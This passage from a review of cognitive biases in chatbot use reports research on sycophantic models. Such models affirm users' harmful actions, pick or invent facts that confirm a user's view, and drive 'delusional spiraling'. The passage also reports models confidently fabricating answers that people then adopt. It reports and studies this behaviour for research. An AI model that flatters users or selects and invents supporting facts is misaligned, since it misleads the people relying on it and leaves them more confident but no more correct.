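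Gemma and GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far after opposing advice as Bayes' rule would justify, but rose only slightly too far after supporting advice. For example, if a model is 80 per cent sure of an answer and a source that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37 per cent, and it would switch.

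These two tendencies make it hard to check an answer within the same conversation. If the neighbour asks about the primer again without adding anything, the chatbot will probably repeat itself. If the neighbour objects, the chatbot may give way too easily. Either way, the neighbour learns little about whether the first answer was right.

Mistakes that persist are a particular problem when a user explains a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, giving each model either the full instructions at once or the same information over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average in the longer conversations, mostly because the models became less reliable. Models that made a mistake tended not to recover. For example, a chatbot might assume early on that the neighbour's walls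 are bare plaster, and keep planning for bare plaster after learning that they are painted.

Newer work suggests that the problem remains but is not inevitable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still do worse over several turns. Training smaller models to respond to a gradual explanation as they would to complete instructions restored 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue that the models have the ability, and attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean.

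Repetition could also make a persistent error more convincing. A user who sees the same assumption in four consecutive replies may count it as four pieces of evidence, even though the last three only follow from the first.

### How agreement builds confidence without knowledge

Two formal models explain how a conversation with an agreeable chatbot could make even a perfectly rational person too confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who asks a chatbot for evidence about a hypothesis. A neutral chatbot picks examples from the world as it is, so the person approaches the truth as they see more of them. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, but the person doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

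Let *h* be a hypothesis, *d*₀ what the person knew at the start and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. Batista and Griffiths show that

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where the average covers all the hypotheses the person might have proposed and all the examples the chatbot might then have given. So the conversation brings people no closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 people choose between two hypotheses, and 60 choose the right one. The chatbot gives each of them examples that fit their choice. After a long conversation, about 60 people are almost certain of the right hypothesis and 40 are almost certain of the wrong one. Everyone is more confident, but no more people are right.

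*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models the exchange turn by turn to explain reported cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability that matches their current belief. An impartial chatbot then reports one of two facts at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever reply best supports the claim the user just voiced, even if it has to invent it.

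Each fact is only 1.5 times as likely under one claim as under the other, so it takes 12 more facts for the false claim than against it to make the user 99 per cent sure. Chandra and colleagues found that within 100 rounds this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly. The chatbot has no aim of its own in this model. The user's beliefs drift a little by chance, the drift affects what the user says next, and the chatbot reinforces it.

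Both models assume a user who takes the chatbot to be impartial, but Chandra's team also simulated one who knows it may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. This user was deceived much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophancy was so frequent that it became obvious. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts also helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to mention, as happened in the summaries of the paint-sprayer review. For the informed user, a chatbot limited to true facts was even more misleading than one that could invent facts. The researchers suggest that this is because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

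These results show that the loop can occur even when the user is rational, but not how often it occurs, because the rates depend on settings chosen for illustration. Real users may change their beliefs less than the simulated ones, since people usually give advice less weight than it deserves.

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, though many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot chose its examples differently for each group.

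| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. People who used it became more confident, but few found the rule. Its examples were all true, so the problem was which ones it chose. Someone who guesses "up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns almost nothing, whereas 20, 4, 16 would refute the guess.

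The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovering the rule. Discovery did not differ significantly between people shown examples that fitted their guess and people shown examples that contradicted it. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because people typically guess a special case of the true rule, and examples that fit such a guess can never disprove it. In the random group, 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess, so the comparison of confidence between these two groups is less secure.

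### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

People are more likely to want agreement when they describe a quarrel than when they work on a number puzzle, and the chatbot gets only their side of the quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

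An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the comparison with people and two of the experiments in detail. The models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer in all of them, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent. On general requests for advice, people approved 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was higher by 47, apparently percentage points, which would make it about 86 per cent.

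In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot designed either to be sycophantic or not to be. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other version, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 804 people read an invented conflict and a single AI response to it. The differences were larger, at about two points for being in the right and one and a half for willingness to repair the relationship. People discussing their own conflict may have moved less because they knew the situation and had presumably already formed a view of it.

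The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so it may have influenced people partly by what it left out. Participants still rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers often train models on users' ratings, so this preference could make later models more sycophantic, creating a second feedback loop that is slower than the one within a single conversation.

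The two experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they do not show how people would have judged the conflict without a chatbot. Some of the gap may exist because the other version persuaded people that they were at fault. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

### A test with real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps. About 420 of its 572 participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The money was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, which had not been told to be agreeable, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice.

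The LLM still affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. This is a fairer comparison than the one with Reddit, where, as Maier and colleagues point out, people tend to be argumentative. Participants also rated the LLM as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

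None of this had a detectable effect on donations:

| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the LLM | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| From another person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

No difference between the groups was statistically significant. This is evidence that a persuasive and agreeable chatbot does not necessarily change what people do. It also shows that ratings of trust predict behaviour poorly, as the experiment with hedged medical answers suggested. But the result does not rule out a moderate effect. The LLM group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the reported statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A drop of £10 would be a third of the average donation.

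An echo might also leave the donation unchanged. A participant who plans to give £25 and gets the chatbot's approval will probably give £25, as they would have done without the chatbot. Initial plans did strongly predict final donations. Agreement should mainly affect how sure people are that their plan is right, as it did in the number puzzle, and the donations do not measure that. In Cheng's experiments, by contrast, the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots took different sides, so people's answers had more room to diverge.

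The model's behaviour changed far more than the participants' did. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations, it suggested an amount about 64 per cent of the time, and those suggestions averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisors. The researchers conclude that the model came to resemble the human advisors by accommodating the user's perspective.

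This also affects how well other findings apply to conversations. Researchers often measure a model's views with isolated prompts, as the Waterloo team did when it tested for status quo bias. In Maier's experiment, isolated prompts would have led researchers to expect the model to advise giving everything away, about £60 more than it suggested on average to people who talked to it.

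## Which other biases enter work done with a language model?

A user can introduce bias before a chatbot answers, by asking a question that assumes the answer, and can misremember the chatbot's idea as their own a week later. The table lists these and other biases in roughly the order a user would meet them. In the last column, "experiment" means that researchers compared groups or conditions, "observation" means that they recorded what people did without isolating the cause, and "conjecture" means that the effect is plausible but has not been directly tested.

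| Stage | Bias | How it arises with an LLM | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Leading question | The question assumes an answer, and the reply stays within that assumption | Asking about the health risks of caffeine instead of its health effects | Experiment |
| Asking | Optimism about the prompt | The user leaves out details and expects the model to know them | Requesting a button without saying how much space to leave around it | Observation |
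| Reading | Anchoring | The first answer becomes the starting point for the user's judgement | Planning for 55 hours after reading 60 | Experiment |
| Reading | Trust in fluent or confident text | An answer that sounds sure seems more likely to be right | Believing a wrong answer that carries no hedge | Experiment |
| Reading | Framing and selection | The wording or choice of facts favours one option | Buying a sprayer after reading a summary that omits the clogged nozzle | Experiment |
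| Reading | Narrative preference | The user attends to one part of a long answer | Following advice on how a web page works and ignoring advice on how it looks | Observation |
| Checking | Automation bias | The answer takes the place of a check | Pasting in code without reading it | Experiment |
| Checking | Early stopping | An answer that seems to work ends the search | Keeping code because it runs | Observation |
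| Checking | Confirmation bias | The user accepts what fits their beliefs and doubts the rest | Dismissing a correct fix because an earlier one failed | Observation |
| Deciding | Mistaking an echo for support | The model repeats the user's view | Becoming surer that the walls need no primer | Experiment |
| Deciding | Status quo bias | The model favours existing arrangements | Advice to keep a policy that the model would have advised against introducing | Experiment on models, conjecture for users |
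| Deciding | Persisting with a failing prompt | Every reply offers another fix, and the user has already spent time | Running the same faulty code again and again | Observation |
| Looking back | Source confusion | The user's and the model's contributions merge in memory | Claiming a chatbot's idea a week later | Experiment |
| Looking back | Illusion of understanding | A clear explanation feels like knowledge | Being unable to explain primer without the chatbot | Conjecture |
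| Looking back | Narrowing of ideas | Many users receive similar suggestions | Neighbours who all choose the same wall colour | Experiment |

### From 239 biases to 15 categories

The most detailed catalogue of biases in work with LLMs comes from programming. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) combined 37 biases from an earlier review of software engineering with Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, for a total of 239. They removed 8 duplicates, 1 bias with contradictory definitions and 77 that have no bearing on work with an LLM, such as pareidolia, which concerns images, leaving 153. With a cognitive psychologist, they classed 63 as heuristics, logical fallacies or other effects, and sorted the remaining 90 into 15 categories by how they influence decisions.

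The table gives shortened definitions and shows how many of the LLM-related actions the team observed fell into each category. It also shows how many of those actions the developers later reversed, meaning they undid, redid or discarded them. One action could fall into several categories.

| Category | Definition | LLM-related actions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Preferring a solution that satisfies quickly, or brings a feeling of belonging, although it will cause errors later | 156 | 46 |
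| Suggester preference | Preferring suggestions from a more systematic or automated source without evidence that it performs better | 102 | 22 |
| Familiarity preference | Preferring familiar tools or approaches even when they work less well | 89 | 25 |
| Memory bias | Reacting to whatever is most recent or easiest to remember | 80 | 26 |
| Belief confirmation | Choosing options or interpreting information according to prior beliefs | 77 | 26 |
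| Fixation | Holding to initial assumptions despite new information, contrary evidence or a changed task | 76 | 33 |
| Optimism/pessimism | Misjudging one's abilities or the chance of success, or feeling too positive or negative about new technology | 41 | 15 |
| Self-preference | Favouring one's own work or judgement when better alternatives exist | 31 | 12 |
| Humanisation | Seeing human traits, emotions or intentions in AI tools | 14 | 3 |
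| Risk avoidance | Choosing certainty over the best outcome | 12 | 2 |
| Narrative preference | Focusing on one perspective and ignoring others | under 10 | – |
| Generalisation | Applying a group's features to an individual, or the reverse, and deciding on that basis | under 10 | – |
| Comparison | Judging an option differently beside others than alone | under 10 | – |
| Resort to default | Taking the default without looking for alternatives, even when it is not the best option | 0 | – |
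| Conspiracy | Seeing meaning in data or events where there is none | 0 | – |

Some categories are very broad. Fixation, for instance, includes anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and functional fixedness (seeing only an object's usual use), which have different causes, so a count of fixation doesn't show how often any one of them occurred.

### How often developers seemed biased

Zhou's team observed seven students and seven professional developers, who each worked on their own project for an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code, running it or writing a prompt, and 808 of these involved an LLM. They coded 983 of the 2,013 actions, or 48.8 per cent, as biased.

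The researchers coded 456 of the 808 LLM-related actions as biased (56.4 per cent), compared with 527 of the 1,205 actions without an LLM (43.7 per cent). By these counts, from the body of the paper, LLM-related actions made up 46.4 per cent of all biased actions, not 56.4 per cent as the abstract mistakenly states.

Instant gratification appeared in 19.3 per cent of LLM-related actions and suggester preference in 12.6 per cent. Fixation had the highest reversal rate, at 43 per cent, but instant gratification led to more reversals in total because it was more common.

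These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted what people did and said. They settled disagreements by discussion, and nobody compared the developers' choices with a correct decision. Some of the labels are debatable. The team coded saying "please" to a chatbot as humanisation, but it may just be habit. One developer used ChatGPT to write a long database query because he wanted to avoid errors, and the team coded this as risk avoidance, though it could equally be good judgement.

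Developers reversed 29.8 per cent of the biased LLM-related actions, and the paper's totals imply a rate of about 29 per cent for the rest. If the labels picked out poor decisions, the gap should have been larger. This test is imperfect too, since programmers often try something and undo it, and an error that nobody notices within the hour goes unreversed. Still, it gives little reason to read the figure of 56.4 per cent biased as an error rate.

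The higher rate of bias in LLM-related actions is also uncertain. The statistical tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people. Developers may also turn to an LLM for the parts of a task they would have struggled with anyway. When the team applied ten older categories from research on programming without LLMs, 47 per cent of all actions counted as biased, compared with 46 per cent in the study that introduced those categories. The two studies involved different people and projects, but the comparison doesn't suggest that LLMs made programming much more biased overall.

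In a separate survey, 22 developers read scenarios illustrating the categories. At least half thought that each of the 15 categories except humanisation harmed development. The survey shows that developers find the categories plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the biases occur.

### Biases that other catalogues add

Zhou's catalogue covers only the person using the LLM. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) cover a broader range of biases in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions; statistical and computational bias, which comes from unrepresentative data or faulty processing; and human bias. Their intended readers are people who build, deploy and govern AI, and the definitions reflect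 this. For example, they illustrate the sunk cost fallacy with a development team that brings an AI application to market because it has already spent so much on it, rather than with a user who keeps rewriting a prompt.

Catalogues can also use different names for the same behaviour, so counting their entries is a poor way to compare them. For example, NIST's glossary defines "human reporting bias" as relying on automation instead of searching for information oneself, which is close to what other researchers call automation bias.

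*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022) reviews 37 papers on AI systems that explain their decisions. The reviewers found that biases influence how people design explanations and can distort the user studies that evaluate them. Explanations can also reduce some biases and strengthen others. Brand (2023), in a summary with the same title, says the review covers 53 biases and that the reviewers often prefer to call them "explanatory heuristics" because a mental shortcut need not lead to an error, a distinction that would have improved Zhou's coding.

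*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) lists six biases in AI output for literature research. Four concern which papers an AI tool finds, because it may favour recent, English-language, open-access or highly cited work. The other two are framing and a tendency to confirm that a supposed research gap exists. A reader who checks every paper in the answer could still get a distorted picture, because the answer doesn't show which papers are missing. The list is teaching material and does not measure how common each bias is.

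### Leading questions

People often build their expectations into a question without noticing. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 people. In one, 713 participants named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search query. Those who thought it healthy tended to ask about its benefits, and those who thought it unhealthy tended to ask about its risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8 per cent said they had wanted to confirm what they believed.

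Another study tested how much the slant of a question matters when a chatbot answers it. The researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime, even though the replies also acknowledged the opposing view. (The paper gives 0.1 for a fourth topic, caffeine, which is too small to fit the significance level it reports and may be a misprint.)

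A slanted search can affect behaviour as well. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 per cent of those who searched Google for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who searched for its risks.

The researchers assigned the queries in both of these experiments, so the results show the effect a fully slanted question can have. People's own questions probably have a smaller effect. In another study, 751 people searched Google about caffeine, using either their own query or a balanced one. Their earlier beliefs predicted their later ones with a coefficient of 0.64 after their own query and 0.55 after the balanced one. The slant of the queries explained only about 0.05 of the 0.64, so beliefs persisted mostly for other reasons. A second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs, perhaps because people asked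 much the same thing again.

People often ask chatbots leading questions. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, analysed 11,000 conversations with chatbots about health. About 23 per cent of the messages seeking a treatment recommendation were leading, for example by asking whether a certain drug would work instead of which drug would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading messages. Both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 (24 per cent), and at least one did in 36 (48 per cent).

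Patients bring false assumptions to human doctors too. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects 1,103 patient questions that physicians had redirected and identifies 1,875 false or harmful assumptions in them. A physician who notices such an assumption can point it out, whereas a chatbot may answer the question as asked.

A false lead harms some models' accuracy far more than others'. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of nine models that search for information before answering. A false lead lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42, mainly because it disrupted their searches. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.

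### Stopping at the first adequate answer

A search engine returns a list of pages that may disagree, while a chatbot typically returns one finished answer. Chatbot users therefore see fewer reminders that other answers exist, and may stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

It is often sensible to stop checking an answer. Suppose a further check takes 5 minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a mistake. If missing the mistake would waste two hours, the check saves 12 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If missing it would waste only 20 minutes, the check saves 2 minutes on average, so stopping makes more sense. Early stopping is a bias when people stop because the answer looks complete, without considering the consequences of a mistake.

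Zhou and colleagues saw behaviour of this kind. One student copied styling code for a web page from ChatGPT without being sure it would work. It overwrote the existing code and broke the page, and the student had to use ChatGPT again to restore it. Another participant pasted in a complete program without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with a second AI tool until, seven minutes later, a version ran without errors. Writing the program himself might well have taken him longer, which helps explain why the habit is attractive.

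The frequency of early stopping is hard to measure from conversation records. In Paruchuri and colleagues' data, 55 per cent of the health conversations ended after one question and answer, but some of those users may have had all they needed, and others may have kept searching elsewhere. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot project that collects people's conversations with LLMs and their accounts of how those conversations went, users reported failure in only 12 per cent of single-turn conversations. This suggests that most users had a reason to stop, although they can only report the failures they notice.

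### Persisting with a failing prompt

Other users keep prompting for too long. They commit the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of the time, money or effort already spent on it. Suppose the neighbour has spent 40 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce a painting schedule. Each new prompt takes 4 minutes and has a one-in-five chance of working, so success will take another 20 minutes on average. If the neighbour could write the schedule by hand in 10 minutes, they should stop prompting, regardless of the 40 minutes already spent. The failed prompts matter only as evidence that the next one may fail too.

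A chatbot can hide that evidence, because it tends to follow each failure with another equally confident fix. In *AI Sprints* (2025), a researcher describes being encouraged by an LLM's positive replies to persist with a software project that turned out to be unworkable. Habit may also contribute. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that people who seldom used ChatGPT varied their prompts less than frequent users did. People who often used search engines also varied their prompts less, and seemed to treat a prompt like a search query that needs only a small change.

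One of Zhou's developers copied code from ChatGPT to read a file and got an error. She blamed the software environment and kept copying the same code before she noticed that the file's location was wrong. The researchers classified this as fixation, but sunk cost may not have been involved, since she may have been wrong about what caused the error.

In *MonitrLLM*, users reported failure in 30 per cent of conversations with follow-up prompts, two and a half times the rate for conversations with a single prompt. Difficult tasks probably lead to both more prompts and more failures, so this doesn't show that persisting causes failures. An experiment to isolate the effect of sunk cost would have to vary how much effort people had already spent while keeping the next prompt's chance of success the same.

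Users are unlikely to pick up the sunk cost bias from the model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B for it under twelve combinations of conditions and found practically none. But a model without the bias can still encourage it in a user by always proposing another attempt.

### Mistaking the model's knowledge for one's own

After working with a chatbot, people may forget which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones and had to say whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone or from work with the chatbot.

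People were worst at remembering the source when they had shared the work with the chatbot. Compared with ideas they had thought of and written up alone, their odds of naming the right source were 95 per cent lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, and 86 per cent lower when they had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence. If people were right 95 per cent of the time about work done alone, they would be right about 49 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

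People credited the chatbot with some of their own work and themselves with some of the chatbot's. They were less confident about work that involved the chatbot, but still overestimated their accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Someone who remembers a chatbot's claim as their own may see no reason to check it, and if the chatbot later repeats the claim, they may count that as independent support.

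*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex subject better than they do. A user who has just read a chatbot's clear account of why bare plaster needs primer may feel able to explain it, and find out otherwise only when they try without the chatbot. The taxonomy proposes that such users overestimate their ability to spot errors, but it defines the bias without testing for it. The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues comes closer to a test. People with early access to a chatbot remembered less of their documents than people without one, but the experiment didn't establish whether they overestimated what they knew.

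### Similar ideas from many users

A suggestion can help each person who receives it and still leave a group with fewer ideas. Imagine that people choose among 20 equally popular wall colours. Two of them will pick the same one 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a chatbot recommends sage green, one of the 20, to everyone, and that 40 per cent follow the advice while the rest choose as before. Sage green's share rises to 43 per cent and each other colour's falls to 3 per cent, so the chance that two people match is

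0.43² + 19 × 0.03² ≈ 0.20,

or four times as high. Everyone may be happy with their walls, and no one would notice the change without looking at the neighbours'. In practice, a chatbot's suggestions vary between users, which makes the effect smaller.

Experiments that examine each person's ideas separately cannot detect this. Zindulka and colleagues cite one in which novice designers who used an image generator produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Qin and colleagues' brainstorming experiment also measured variety within each person's list.

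Researchers have to compare different people's work to measure narrowing across users. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser did this with short stories in 2024. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more alike than those by unaided writers. All the suggestions came from the same model, so the stories might vary more if the writers used different models.

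## How often do ordinary users adopt a model's errors?

When many people consult the same chatbot, they can all pick up the same mistake. Researchers have tested how often people adopt a chatbot's errors by making it give wrong answers, and in most of these experiments people adopted many of them. In one, those who consulted the chatbot repeated its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. People resisted more often when they learned immediately that earlier answers were wrong, but they seldom get such quick feedback outside the laboratory.

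### How researchers measure error adoption

Researchers usually plant the errors so that they know when the model is wrong. They write false answers in advance, instruct the model to give false answers, or choose questions that the model gets wrong. They also need a comparison group without AI, because people make mistakes on their own.

Suppose 100 people have to work out how much paint a room needs, and they may ask a chatbot that always gives the same wrong figure. Fifty ask, and 40 of them repeat the figure. Of the 50 who don't ask, 15 arrive at the same wrong figure on their own. In a second group of 100 people with no chatbot, 35 give that figure. The error adoption rate is 80 per cent among those who consulted the chatbot and 40 per cent among all 100 users. The chatbot raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, from 35 to 55 per cent.

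Experiments also differ in whether people choose to see the model's advice. Those who ask for it may know less about the subject or trust AI more than those who don't, so the rate at which they adopt errors may not apply to everyone. Showing the advice to all participants avoids this problem, but the resulting rate includes people who would never have asked.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

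In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult an AI. Their three preregistered experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a brush and a tin of paint cost £11 together, and the tin costs £10 more than the brush. Many people say the brush costs £1, but it costs 50p.

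A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Across all users, people consulted it and adopted its error on about 42 per cent of the puzzles it was set to get wrong.

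People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 per cent when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77 per cent against 65 per cent, and it did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The loss of 14 points is a better measure, although it is an average over all users. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, the loss on those puzzles was 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. So of every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, users repeated it in about 80, but would otherwise have answered correctly in only about 27.

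In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72 per cent, against 75 per cent without a limit). Pay and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the AI, compared with 20 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

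Pay and feedback did not remove the harm, however. They raised accuracy from 42 to 64 per cent on puzzles without the chatbot and from 31 to 46 per cent on puzzles where it was wrong, so the gap grew from about 12 points to 19. The figures without the chatbot are less precise because they come from one puzzle per person. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

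Shaw and Nave call the pattern they found cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, such as by using a calculator for one step of a problem. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they treat as a set of specific errors that people make with automated tools. Surrender is a broader dependence, in which the user stops deliberating altogether. They add that surrender need not be irrational if the AI is more accurate than the person.

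Surrender is easier to distinguish from automation bias in theory than in the data. If automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, most cases of surrender would qualify. Shaw and Nave also did not observe whether people had stopped thinking. They classed a consultation as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer, which across the three experiments happened in 73 per cent of consultations where the chatbot was wrong. Someone who thought hard about the brush and the tin but still found £1 convincing would be counted too.

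In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The link with test scores may partly reflect ability at the puzzles, because it is easier to reject a wrong answer when you can work out the right one.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The puzzles measured only whether people were right or wrong, but someone who is unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that text on the internet seldom mentions,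 so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made something up.

In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the model's answer, and in the last one everyone saw it. From the second experiment on, the answers were ones the model had given in the first. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. The table uses the paper's numbering.

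| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (answer shown to all) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
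| 4 (answer shown to all) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the model almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. It also reduced the number of right answers, so some people must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Across all the groups without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it. The paper's abstract describes confidence as nearly doubling, which fits the result with money at stake, but without money it rose to about two and a half times its original level.

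The extra answers were costly. With these payments, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, people without AI were right on about 45 per cent of the questions they chose to answer, and people with AI on about 17 per cent. At those rates, someone without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 36 cents.

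Marcoccia and colleagues do not report an error adoption rate, but their list of recorded answers allows a rough check. Each person who asked the model a question saw one of three recorded answers to it. The researchers describe all 18 answers as incorrect, but under their own marking scheme one was right (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white football shirt with blue trim, where they accepted "white"). Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6 and 11 per cent. People who had access to the recorded answers and no money at stake scored between 7 and 11 per cent, hardly better than if they had copied every answer.

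The model was unusually bad at these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed to identify a car in one of the films but were often right about the other details, so a user would probably have gained from asking one of them. The experiments show how people react to wrong advice, but not whether they would decline to answer so rarely if the advice were usually right, in which case answering would often be sensible.

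### False labels and convincing reasons

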